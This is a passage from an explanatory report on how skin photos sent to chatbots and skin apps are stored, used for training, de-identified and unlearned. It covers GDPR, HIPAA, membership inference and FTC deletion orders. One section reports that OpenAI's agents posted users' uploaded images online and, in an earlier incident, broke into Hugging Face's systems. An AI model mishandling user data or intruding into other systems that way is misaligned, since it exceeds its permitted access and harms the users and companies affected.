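That made Health more convenient, but it also changed which photos OpenAI promises not to train on. The promise now covers medical records and Apple Health data that the user has connected, and conversations that use them. The ordinary training setting applies to every other conversation, even one entirely about a disease.

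For example, a woman might connect her medical records to ChatGPT and leave training on. She uploads a photo of a scaly elbow, and ChatGPT asks whether it may check her medicines. She agrees, so OpenAI will not train on that conversation. A few days later, she photographs the same elbow in a new chat and asks which moisturiser to buy. ChatGPT does not consult her records this time, so OpenAI may train on the new photo.

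She could probably tell the two conversations apart by the permission request. But OpenAI lets users turn these requests off by choosing "always allow", which would make it harder for her to tell. She could type "@Health" to make ChatGPT include her health information. The stronger promise would then apparently cover the photo, but only because she had let ChatGPT read more of her medical history.

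Users who haven't connected anything get no special protection against having their data used for training. The January design was better for someone who just wants to ask about a rash.

| | Ordinary chat | Chat in the January Health space | Chat using connected health data since July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, unless the user opts out | No | No, whatever the user's setting |
| Memory | Can carry over to other chats | Stayed inside Health | Can carry over to other chats |
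| Deletion | Within 30 days of the user deleting the chat | Same | Same, but the user must disconnect records separately |
| Human review | Possible | No promise against it | No promise against it |

ChatGPT can also now create memories from a conversation that uses Health and use them in later chats, although it does not create them directly from the connected records. Users can avoid creating memories by turning memory off or using Temporary Chat.

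OpenAI's privacy notice for Health lists training among the user's choices and mentions memories as well as conversations. If ChatGPT remembers a recurrent groin rash from a protected conversation and mentions it in an ordinary one, the launch announcement does not settle whether the second conversation is also protected. Read literally, the promise covers conversations that use connected data, which would not include one that draws only on a memory.

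When a user disconnects a hospital or Apple Health from ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. But anything ChatGPT has already repeated in a conversation stays there until the user deletes that conversation. An uploaded photo is part of the conversation, so disconnecting the hospital doesn't delete it.

### Why Europeans get the ordinary rules

Europeans have never had access to Health. In January, OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In July it narrowed the launch to the United States. By 17 November it had announced versions for Mac computers and Android phones but no date for other countries, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026).

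Someone in the Netherlands or the UK who asks ChatGPT about a rash is therefore using the ordinary service, where the training setting is on by default. They have stronger legal rights than an American user, but the company promises them less.

It is doubtful that this default is lawful for her photo. OpenAI has named legitimate interests as its legal basis for training in Europe. That basis is not enough for health data, and a user who never changed the setting has not given explicit consent.

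OpenAI's best argument is that it does not set out to collect rash photos, which are a tiny part of what people upload. If the digital omnibus's exception for incidental health data becomes law, OpenAI could try to rely on it. But OpenAI promotes its chatbot for health questions and counts the hundreds of millions of people who ask them, which makes it harder to describe the data as incidental.

### The defaults at other chatbot companies

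The table compares personal accounts on ChatGPT and four rival chatbots. The rivals' terms are as of late 2025, and companies change such terms often.

| Chatbot | Training on users' chats | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On unless the user switches it off | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude (Anthropic) | On unless the user switches it off | Up to five years if training is on; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion |
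| Meta AI | On, with no general off switch in the United States and an objection form in Europe | No fixed limit |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | On in many countries unless the user switches it off | 18 months, unless the user deletes them sooner |
| Grok (xAI) | On unless the user switches it off | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |

A chatbot maker can change its training default quickly. Until 2025, Anthropic did not normally train on consumers' chats. That autumn, it asked existing users to accept new terms on a screen where the training switch was already on. Pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent under the GDPR, and a switch that is already on has the same weakness. Anthropic's opt-out also does not cover feedback, according to the extract from its terms in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Privacy Policy (ROW)*, so a user who opts out can still hand over a photo for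 training by commenting on the answer.

Microsoft says that before training on pictures, it also removes data such as the time and place of the photo and blurs faces. Blurring an acne selfie would protect the user rather well, because it would remove most of what the photo could teach a model about acne. Face blurring would not protect someone who uploads a close-up of their groin, since the photo has no face in it.

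### When a skin app forwards the photo

The small skin apps described earlier send photos to the same companies, but through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's model. EasyGlow sends selfies to OpenAI, and Skin AI Checker sends photos to Anthropic. The terms for developers usually limit the use of submitted data for training more strictly than the terms for consumers do.

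OpenAI does not train on data from API accounts unless an administrator opts in. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training on customers' content. Anthropic normally deletes the photo and the answer within 30 days, but it can keep material flagged for abuse longer. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore be less likely to train on a selfie sent through a skin app than on one the user uploads directly to ChatGPT or Claude.

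Google's terms for developers depend on whether the developer pays. Under the 2025 terms for the Gemini API, Google could use material sent through the free version to improve its products, and human reviewers could read it. Google told developers not to send personal or sensitive information through the free version. It did not use material sent through the paid version to improve its products, but logged it for a limited time to detect abuse.

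A student or hobbyist building a skin app has an obvious reason to choose the free version. Users can't tell which version an app runs on, because "we use Google Gemini to analyse your photo" would be true of both. Europeans have more protection. Google applied its stricter data rules to developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom even on the free version, and required developers anywhere to use the paid version for apps offered to users there.

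Google also barred developers from using the API to give medical advice, or using it in apps that target or are likely to attract people under 18. An acne app would have trouble complying with the age rule, and a mole checker with the ban on medical advice.

Under the GDPR, the app's developer is normally the controller, and the model company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is its processor. A user who wants her selfie deleted can ask the developer, which must then make sure the model company deletes it too. She may have no account with the model company and no other practical way to find the photo.

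A one-person developer cannot negotiate with a company the size of Google and has to accept its standard terms. According to the EDPB, a controller that accepts unlawful terms is still responsible for them, even if it accepted them because its supplier is much bigger.

The developer may also keep its own copy of the photo. The model company's promises cover only what that company does with the photo, so the user needs the developer's promises to be sound as well. Someone who uploads a photo to ChatGPT depends mainly on OpenAI's promises.

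### Apple's rule on sharing data with AI companies

In November 2025, Apple changed its review guidelines, the rules for apps in its store. An app must now clearly disclose where it will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and get the user's explicit permission first.

Apple's rule is stricter than the GDPR on one point. The GDPR lets a developer leave processors such as Anthropic off the consent screen, but under Apple's rule an iPhone user should learn where her selfie is going and be able to stop it before it is sent. Phrases such as "AI services", which Georgiou and colleagues found in many wellness apps' policies, would hardly tell her where it is going.

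A good permission screen might read: "Send this photo to OpenAI to analyse your skin? OpenAI may keep it for up to 30 days." With Yes and No buttons and a link to the details, it would also meet much of the GDPR's standard for explicit consent to the analysis. The app's developer would need to ask a separate question before using the photo for training.

Apple's rule does not cover Android apps or websites. Apple enforces it by rejecting or removing apps, which does not give users a right to compensation. Enforcement is also hard if the app first sends the photo to the developer's own server, because Apple's reviewers would see the photo go to the developer but not where it went next. Outside researchers who record an app's traffic face the same problem.

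### Does accepting the terms count as consent?

Two American lawsuits from 2026 concern what ChatGPT users agreed to. Neither is about skin photos, but both could affect people who upload them.

In the first lawsuit, a user claims that OpenAI wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. In a filing on 19 August, OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff of the federal court in the Southern District of California to dismiss the case. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes its central argument, that the claims fail "because she consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy". OpenAI says it expressly warns users in those documents that it may disclose information about their use of ChatGPT, including their prompts, to third parties.

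This argument is a serious defence to an American privacy claim, because consent defeats many such claims and American courts often hold people to terms they accepted without reading. In Europe it would not work for health data, because accepting general terms is not explicit consent.

Even in California, the argument depends on how an ordinary reader would have understood the documents. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Huff held that the test for consent is whether a reasonable user would have understood that she was agreeing to the particular practice. Google had pointed to its general privacy policy, but a separate notice for its Chrome browser suggested that the browser would not send Google certain data. The court sent the case back because the lower court had not asked how a reasonable user would read the two together.

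OpenAI could face a similar difficulty. It tells users on its consumer privacy page, "We don’t share your conversations with advertisers or marketing partners". If OpenAI did disclose a user's prompts to Meta and Google, and she had read that sentence, she would be surprised to learn that she had agreed to it. Whether OpenAI does face this difficulty may depend on what the page said when she used ChatGPT, and on whether OpenAI sent those companies her words or only technical data about her visit.

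In the second case, two users filed a proposed class action in September, seeking to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI misled them about how private the chatbot is.

These are allegations, and OpenAI can answer that its help pages disclose review by contractors. The users' best argument may be that someone can know a contractor might investigate abuse without expecting one to read an ordinary question about a rash. If reviewers also see attachments, the same dispute covers the photo, and it is more intrusive for a stranger to look at a user's groin than to read the word "rash".

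Human review could continue even if the users win. OpenAI could respond by offering a separate choice or a clearer notice, much as SkinVision and Skin Analytics tell patients that staff may look at their pictures.

### The leak of ChatGPT users' images

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had posted ChatGPT users' uploaded images to image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, so a stranger was unlikely to find them by chance. "This is not an appropriate use of this data," OpenAI said in the statement quoted by Constantin. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, this was the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

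OpenAI had the images because it was keeping them for training. *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company had stored them in anonymised form. Before training, OpenAI removes account details and runs a filter that strips out names, contact details and account numbers. These details are not the main risk in a photo of someone's face. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anonymised data could still contain personal details, according to Constantin.

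OpenAI declined to say whether the pictures were AI-generated or identified real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. There is no evidence that any of them was a skin photo, but a rash photo uploaded with training switched on would have been eligible for the same collection.

The number of people affected is also uncertain. Most reports refer to 53 images, whereas Mills describes 53 "instances". The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that the figure could mean 53 images or 53 users, who might each have uploaded several. OpenAI says it cannot link the images to accounts, so it may be unable to settle the question and presumably could not warn the people whose pictures it had exposed.

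Mills writes that these users' data were eligible for training because they had not opted out. That is more accurate than the Brussels Times's statement that they "had agreed" to training. Some users may have wanted to help improve ChatGPT, but others had probably never seen the opt-out setting.

By the time of the announcement, the hosting companies had removed most of the images at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI was still trying to get the rest taken down. It said the leaks happened before it added safeguards in response to a more serious incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Constantin reports that OpenAI had also paused training and expected its wider review to take months.

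Three days after the announcement, ChatGPT's training setting was still on by default, so users who wanted to keep their photos out of training had to turn it off themselves. OpenAI did not use photos that skin apps sent through its API for training unless the developer had opted in.

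## Can a photo be made anonymous or removed from a trained model?

OpenAI had removed account details from the ChatGPT images that its agents posted online, but a picture can still identify the person in it. SkinVision, Skin Analytics and Google also say they de-identify or anonymise at least some photos.

### What identifies someone in a skin photo

A full-face acne selfie identifies the person in it to anyone who knows her and to face recognition software. Tattoos, jewellery, birthmarks and objects in the background can also identify someone, according to *Current Landscape of Generative Adversarial Networks for Facial Deidentification in Dermatology*. Whole-body photographs, which some clinics take to track moles, may show several of these. Lee, Betz-Stablein and colleagues (2022), in *The Future of Precision Prevention for Advanced Melanoma*, warn that existing health privacy frameworks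 do not address the nudity in such pictures or the difficulty of de-identifying patients who are recognisable by sight.

The pattern of moles on a back may be distinctive too. If a back is divided into 100 squares, ten moles in different squares can be arranged in about 17 trillion ways. This number makes matching two photos look easier than it is, because moles are not spread at random and people gain and lose them. A close-up of a single mole shows almost none of the pattern.

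Distinctive skin identifies someone only if there is something to compare it with, such as a beach photo on social media or an earlier picture in a medical record. A stranger who finds only a close-up of a mole probably can't tell whose it is. But if the phone saved its location in the image file, a photo taken at home reveals roughly where the person lives.

Answers linked to a photo can also help identify the person in it. For example, a dataset might give the age, sex and US state of 5,000 people. With 80 possible ages, two sexes and 50 states, there are 8,000 combinations. If people were spread evenly among them, more than half would be the only person with their combination. Grouping ages into ten-year bands, as Google did for SCIN, would leave 800 combinations and make fewer than 1% of people unique. In reality, people in small states would be more likely to be unique.

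### Hiding the person without hiding the disease

Removing the file data reduces a photo's usefulness the least, because it leaves the picture unchanged. A developer studying how moles grow needs to know when each photo was taken, but it can record the number of days since the user's first photo instead of the date.

Cropping out identifying features works well for a photo of a single mole. In *Ambiguities in cutaneous leishmaniasis classification and the need for consensus*, a study of a parasitic skin disease in Ethiopia, researchers cropped photos to the affected skin where they could and blurred identifying features. The patients had agreed to share their data only if nobody could identify them. But a tight crop also removes information doctors use. Shingles usually forms a band on one side of the body and psoriasis often affects both elbows, but a close-up of one patch doesn't show either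 pattern.

Photos of faces are harder to anonymize, because blurring the identifying features also blurs the disease. For rosacea, which mainly reddens the centre of the face, *Privacy-Preserving Automated Rosacea Detection Based on Medically Inspired Region of Interest Selection* (2025) proposes a mask that keeps the areas where redness usually appears and removes the rest. This method depends on knowing in advance where the disease will appear, so it would suit a rosacea app better than an app meant to detect any rash.

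Medical journals have traditionally put a black bar over the patient's eyes. *How much of a face is a face* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could undo this. The researchers replaced different features of 10,000 computer-generated faces with random noise and had an image generator fill in the gaps. Face recognition software then compared each rebuilt face with its original. Excluding failed reconstructions left results for 8,702 faces.

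The software matched 98.87% of the rebuilt faces to the originals when only the eyes were covered. Covering three features reduced the match rate to between 47% and 71%, depending on the features. Covering the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth reduced it to 33.93%, and covering nearly twice that area made little further difference.

The software compared each face with the correct original, so these percentages do not mean that a stranger could name a third of masked patients. A stranger would have to find the original among millions of other faces and would get many false matches. The generator also did not need to recover the missing eyes exactly, because much of the real face was still visible. Still, the experiment shows that a black bar over the eyes is almost useless against software. An acne photo without eyebrows, eyes, nose or mouth still shows the cheeks and forehead.

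A developer can also replace the identifying parts of a photo with synthetic ones. *Semantics versus Identity* (2025) describes a system in which a model trained to recognise patients finds the most identifying regions of a medical image. The system blocks those regions, and an image generator redraws the picture. The developer chooses how much to block. The main demonstration uses X-rays. In a skin photo, the redrawing could remove a real rash or add a false one.

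Fully synthetic skin photos have the same problem. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh, 2026) cites a study in which generated pictures of skin disease were often medically wrong and made diagnosis worse. Accuracy improved by 9 to 14 percentage points after researchers used experts' feedback to correct the generator. Synthetic photos can therefore help, but someone has to check them against real disease.

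### HIPAA's two methods and the GDPR's test

Under the safe harbour method, one of HIPAA's two ways to de-identify health data, a clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates, most locations smaller than a state, device numbers and "full-face photographs and any comparable images". The clinic must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. A close-up of a mole can easily meet these requirements, but an acne selfie cannot unless the clinic hides enough of the face. The last item on the list is any other unique identifying characteristic, which would presumably cover an unusual tattoo.

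The other method is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of an expected recipient identifying the patient is very small, and must document the reasoning. This method can let a clinic keep more detail, such as the date of each photo. However, HIPAA sets no number for "very small", so two experts could disagree about whether the same collection qualifies.

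Under the GDPR, data are anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and technology. The GDPR has no list of identifiers to remove, so photos can meet HIPAA's safe harbour standard and still be personal data in Europe. For example, a clinic might remove all 18 HIPAA identifiers from a set of mole photos but keep a list that links each photo's code to a patient. For the clinic, the photos are pseudonymised and the GDPR still applies.

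Destroying the list that links photos to users may not be enough to make the photos anonymous. If an app keeps a user's mole photo in her account and an "anonymous" copy in a research collection, the developer can match the two by comparing the files. The copy can't be anonymous to the developer while the developer still has the original.

The test also depends on technology, which changes. *MirrorNet* (Simkó, 2026) reports recovering a recognisable likeness of a patient from a medical scan with no name attached. This is a single preprint about scans, not skin photos, and producing a likeness is easier than identifying the right patient among many people. But a developer that keeps photos indefinitely has to consider what software might be able to do with them in ten years.

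In September 2025, the CJEU decided a case about who has to be able to identify the person. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

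The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) holds that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had sent Deloitte people's comments labelled with codes instead of names. Such codes might prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, even though the sender still can. But the SRB's duty to inform people applied when it collected their comments and had to be judged from its own position, regardless of whether Deloitte could later identify them. *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

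The ruling helps those who receive skin photos more than those who collect them, and the digital omnibus's article on pseudonymised data would do the same. A university that receives coded close-ups of moles and has no way to trace them to patients may fall outside the GDPR, but the clinic that sent them must still tell patients who will receive their data. Whole-face selfies would probably remain personal data for the university too, because anyone there could run a face search.

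### How a classifier can reveal whose photo it was trained on

A trained classifier contains parameters rather than the photos themselves, but an outsider can sometimes tell whether a particular photo was in the training set. This is called membership inference.

The attack works because classifiers often give slightly higher confidence scores to photos they were trained on. An attacker who already has a photo submits it to the app and compares its score with those from similar models, to judge whether it is higher than it would be if the photo had not been used for training.

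Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured this risk for individual records. For each of seven medical datasets, they trained 200 models on random halves of the data, so that about half the models had trained on any given record. They then calculated:

attack score = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²))

Here m₁ and s₁ are the average and standard deviation of confidence across models trained on the photo, and m₀ and s₀ are the same for models not trained on it. Confidence is on a logarithmic scale, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. The attack score is the chance that a model trained on the photo is more confident about it than a model that was not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the attacker can always tell which model was trained on the photo.

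Suppose models trained on a mole photo are typically about 95% confident in the right diagnosis, and models trained without it are about 73% confident. On the logarithmic scale, these values are about 3 and 1. If the standard deviation is 0.8 in both groups, the score is Φ(1.77), or about 0.96. Knolle and colleagues counted scores of 0.95 or higher as near-perfect.

One of their datasets, Fitzpatrick 17k, consists of 16,523 skin pictures from two online atlases. No picture reached 0.95 with a small model, but 1 in 10,000 did with a somewhat larger one, and 1 in 1,000 did with a much larger type called a vision transformer. The share rose to 1 in 10, or roughly 1,650 pictures, when the researchers gave the vision transformer pictures of 128 by 128 pixels instead of 64 by 64. It was also much better at diagnosis, so a developer that chooses the more accurate model may expose more people. Phone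 photos are far sharper than any of these pictures.

In the main experiments, attacks often did little better than chance when averaged across all records in a dataset, even though some patients were almost completely exposed. A developer that reports only the average could therefore describe its classifier as safe in good faith and be wrong about the patients most at risk.

In practice, an attacker would do worse than the 200-model experiment suggests. Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models using only one borrowed model. The attacks scored 0.61 and 0.65 overall, which is better than guessing but not good enough to be sure about most patients. An app that shows only "low risk" or "high risk" would also give an attacker less information than one that shows a percentage.

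What an attacker learns from finding a photo in a training set depends on the collection. Finding a picture from a public atlas reveals almost nothing. Finding a mole photo in an app's training set suggests that the photo's owner used the app, and finding it in a collection of only melanomas suggests that the owner had cancer. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) makes the same distinction between ordinary and sensitive collections.

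*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that people can usually deny having been in a training set because someone else might share the details the attacker knows about them. This argument is convincing for a record of age, sex and postcode, but less so for a photo, since nobody else has the same picture. A better reason not to worry is that the attacker must already have the photo, and may learn more from looking at it than from the attack.

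Some people also face a higher risk than others. In a mammography dataset, images with suspicious findings were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the full dataset. More generally, small groups tended to be overrepresented among those records. If skin photos follow this pattern, people with darker skin, whom developers most need to recruit, would take a greater risk by contributing.

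Differential privacy is the best-tested defence. During training, the developer limits how much any one photo can change the parameters and adds random noise. Formally, for any two collections D and D′ that differ by one photo, and any set S of possible models:

P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model from D′ is in S) + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less one photo can affect the result. If ε is 1 and δ is close to zero, including the photo can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. Knolle and colleagues found that this protection made attacks less successful, but that at ε = 1 some patients' exposure still exceeded the guaranteed limit. The guarantee applied to each record separately, and many patients had contributed several. Someone who photographs the same mole every month would need a guarantee that covers all her photos together.

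Researchers disagree about how much differential privacy reduces accuracy. *Patch-based Automatic Rosacea Detection Using the ResNet Deep Learning Framework* (2025) says it often reduces diagnostic usefulness, whereas Knolle and colleagues cite recent work with very little loss. A developer with millions of photos can add more noise before accuracy drops than one with 20 examples of a rare cancer.

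### When an image generator reproduces a patient

Unlike a classifier, which returns a diagnosis, an image generator may produce near-copies of some of its training photos. This is called memorisation, and it matters because researchers often propose sharing synthetic images instead of real ones to protect patients.

In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on X-rays and on scans of knees, brains and heart arteries. In the January 2025 version of their results, the generators had memorised an average of 37.2% of the training images, and 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies. For X-rays, the only two-dimensional images in the study, the figures were 32.6% and 54.5%.

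The researchers counted a synthetic image as a copy if its similarity to a training image exceeded a cut-off based on real images from outside the training set, so a copy need not be identical. Many copied knee scans, for example, had the right overall structure but lacked fine detail. A manual check of 100 of the X-ray pairs showed that the software had found 83% of the copies and wrongly flagged about 6% of the new images.

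Rates also vary widely. In *RELICT-NI*, a study of brain images, reviewers judged 90% of the generated CT scans to be replicas, compared with 10% of the generated images of blood vessels. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) review the causes in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*. Small collections, duplicate images, large models and long training all increase memorisation, and generators are more likely to memorise rare classes than common ones. The type of generator also matters, as an older design that Dar and colleagues tested on the X-rays produced reasonable pictures with practically no copies.

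According to Kumarasinghe and colleagues, no one has published a comparable measurement for generators of skin lesion images. The public skin collection they used gives reason to expect some memorisation, because it has 5,364 training images of ordinary moles but only 92 of dermatofibroma, a harmless growth. A generator is most likely to copy images of the rare conditions, and those are the conditions developers most want extra pictures of.

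Kumarasinghe and colleagues generated 275,472 skin images and removed those that were too similar to a real photo. When they added the best remaining images to real photos, one classifier scored about 0.015 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than it did with synthetic images chosen the usual way. But every set they selected was still closer to the training photos than a random sample was. The images that scored as most useful on the usual measure also came from the settings that produced the closest matches to real patients' photos.

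An outsider may be able to recognise a copy of a training photo without having the original. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) describes an attacker who knows one unique feature, such as a swallowed ring on an X-ray, and searches synthetic images for it. If an image generator trained on skin photos reproduced a woman's tattoo and the rash beside it, anyone who knew the tattoo could learn about the rash.

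### When a model itself counts as anonymous

If a model can reveal its training photos, it may contain personal data, and the GDPR would then apply to the model as well as to the photos. The EDPB addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request.

The EDPB says a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous just because it contains only numbers. It counts as anonymous only if the risks of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and of someone obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. When assessing these risks, the developer must consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

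National regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. They can look at how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference. The developer has to document this, and without that evidence it will have trouble proving that its classifier is anonymous, even if it is.

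A small mole classifier that returns only a risk level and has passed tests for individual patients could well meet the standard, but a large generator trained on a few hundred rare rashes probably would not. The Fitzpatrick 17k results fall between these cases. One in ten pictures was highly exposed in the experiment, but a regulator would also have to consider who was likely to have both the photo and the skill to use it.

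The opinion also covers unlawfully trained models. If such a model still contains personal data, the earlier breach can make its later use unlawful too. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its use, but the regulator can still act against the original training. Depending on the case, regulators can order the developer to erase the unlawfully used data, the whole training set or the model itself.

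### Deleting a photo and undoing its influence

When a user withdraws consent, a developer can delete her photo from its database, backups and training collection. These deletions do not change a model the developer has already trained on the photo. The photo's influence is spread across the model's parameters, so the developer cannot remove it by erasing a single one.

Whether the developer must also change the model depends largely on whether the model is anonymous. If it is, the developer has a good argument that deleting the photo is enough. If the model still contains personal data about the user, she may be able to demand that the developer erase that data, which the developer then needs a way to do.

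The surest way to remove a photo from a trained model is to delete the photo and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining for every withdrawal would be wasteful, so researchers have developed sharded training. The developer divides its photos into groups called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for instance by choosing the most common one. If someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model for the shard that held their photo.

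With 100,000 photos in 20 shards, each shard holds 5,000, so one withdrawal means retraining on about 5,000 photos instead of 100,000. The saving shrinks quickly when several people withdraw, because their photos are usually in different shards. If s is the number of shards and w the number of randomly chosen photos withdrawn, the expected number of shards affected is approximately:

s × (1 − (1 − 1/s)^w)

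| Photos withdrawn together | Shards affected on average | Photos to retrain on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 8.0 | about 40,000 |
| 50 | 18.5 | about 92,000 |
| 100 | 19.9 | about 99,000 |

With 50 withdrawals, the developer saves less than a tenth of the work. Handling each withdrawal separately would take even more work, because retraining on 5,000 photos 50 times means processing 250,000 photos. The GDPR normally gives companies a month to respond to a request, so an app could handle withdrawals in monthly batches, but a popular app would soon be retraining almost everything.

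A developer can improve on this by keeping all of a user's photos in the same shard, so that they affect only one model. It can also save a copy of each model at several points in training and restart from the last copy made before the withdrawn photo was used. More shards would reduce the retraining needed for each withdrawal, but each model would then train on fewer photos. In a collection with 20 melanomas on darker skin, each of the 20 models would train on an average of one, which is hardly enough to learn anything.

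Approximate unlearning avoids most of the retraining. The developer adjusts the finished model so that it performs worse on the withdrawn photo, then trains it briefly on the remaining photos to restore accuracy it lost on them. This is fast, but the result only resembles a model trained without the photo. One way to check it is to run membership inference on each withdrawn photo separately, since an average could again hide the photos that are still exposed.

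All these methods depend on the developer controlling every copy of the model. If other companies have already downloaded it, as with Google's openly released MedGemma models, retraining the original doesn't change their copies.

### Everalbum and orders to delete a model

Regulators can avoid having to trace one photo's influence by ordering a company to destroy the whole model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, ordered this of Everalbum, whose app Ever stored and organised people's photos.

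In 2017, Everalbum added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. According to the FTC's complaint, the company later told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but it was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, and sold some of that technology to businesses. It promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but allegedly did not delete any until at least October 2019.

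Everalbum settled the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in May 2021. The company had to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. It also had to delete any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos, and any face embeddings (numerical descriptions of a face) for which it didn't have the user's express consent.

The law firm Mintz (2024) notes that the order gave Everalbum 90 days to comply and covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data. Everalbum therefore could not keep a model by arguing that most of the faces came from public datasets. A similar order against a skin app would cover the photos, any numerical summaries of them and the classifier. The risk of losing years of work gives a developer a much stronger reason to ask for consent properly than the risk of losing only the photos.

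Mintz traces the remedy to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. After Everalbum, the FTC imposed similar orders on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data in a diet app (2022), on Amazon's Ring over videos from home cameras (2023), and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops (2023). *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, whose title includes the legal term for such orders, describes how other enforcers have begun to seek them.

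The FTC may now be less willing to order companies to delete data and algorithms. In March 2026, it settled with the dating site OkCupid and its parent company, Match Group. OkCupid had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in 2014. The settlement bans misleading statements about data practices and requires the companies to certify compliance, according to the OECD's *OkCupid Settles FTC Case Over Unauthorized Sharing of User Photos* (2026). The settlement included no financial penalty. On the same day, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although all options remained available, as quoted in Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

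Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, along with the models it had trained on them, and certified this to the FTC on 7 April, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Some Democrats argued that the settlement did not go far enough, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The deletion shows that a company can identify and destroy models trained on specific photos. But it came 12 years after Clarifai received the photos, when any commercial benefit from the models was probably long past.

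### Keeping photos out of the company's hands

Running the finished classifier on the phone, as VisualDx's software apparently does, avoids the problem of anonymising or deleting users' photos. The app could still send the result elsewhere.

On-device inference may be worse for the people whose photos trained the classifier. Anyone who downloads the app can try to extract the model, and Knolle and colleagues warn that attackers who have a model's parameters pose a greater threat than those who can only submit photos. Phones also have less computing power than servers, so the developer may need a smaller model. A smaller model could be less accurate, though the results for skin pictures suggest that it would also expose fewer people. The developer should still test the model for leaks before releasing the app.

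On-device inference doesn't help a developer that wants to train a model on new photos. Federated learning is meant to allow this without collecting the photos. The developer sends the current model to several hospitals or phones, and each trains it on its own photos and sends back only the changed parameters. The developer then averages the parameters, usually giving more weight to hospitals or phones with more photos. If one hospital has 3,000 photos and another has 1,000, the first hospital's parameters get three-quarters of the weight.

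Federated learning avoids one large store of photos that an employee could misuse or a hacker could steal. As Knolle and colleagues point out, it does not prevent membership inference on the finished model, which has still learned from the photos. The parameter changes can also reveal information, and an attacker who intercepts them is better placed to extract it than an ordinary user. A developer can add differential privacy and encrypt the changes so that the developer sees only their total. These measures make the system more complex and may make the model less accurate.

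The method suits hospitals better than home users. Hospitals can pair their photos with biopsy results, while most home users have only a photo of a mole and no confirmed diagnosis. Training on users' phones would also drain their batteries and produce little a developer could trust.

Federated learning does not remove the need for consent either. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company can be a controller without having access to the data. A developer whose app trains a model on mole photos on a user's phone is therefore probably responsible for that use and needs explicit consent or another exception. If the user later changes her mind, she can delete the photo from her phone, but the developer still has to address the photo's influence on the shared model.

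## Can photos, or what they reveal, be used to target advertising?

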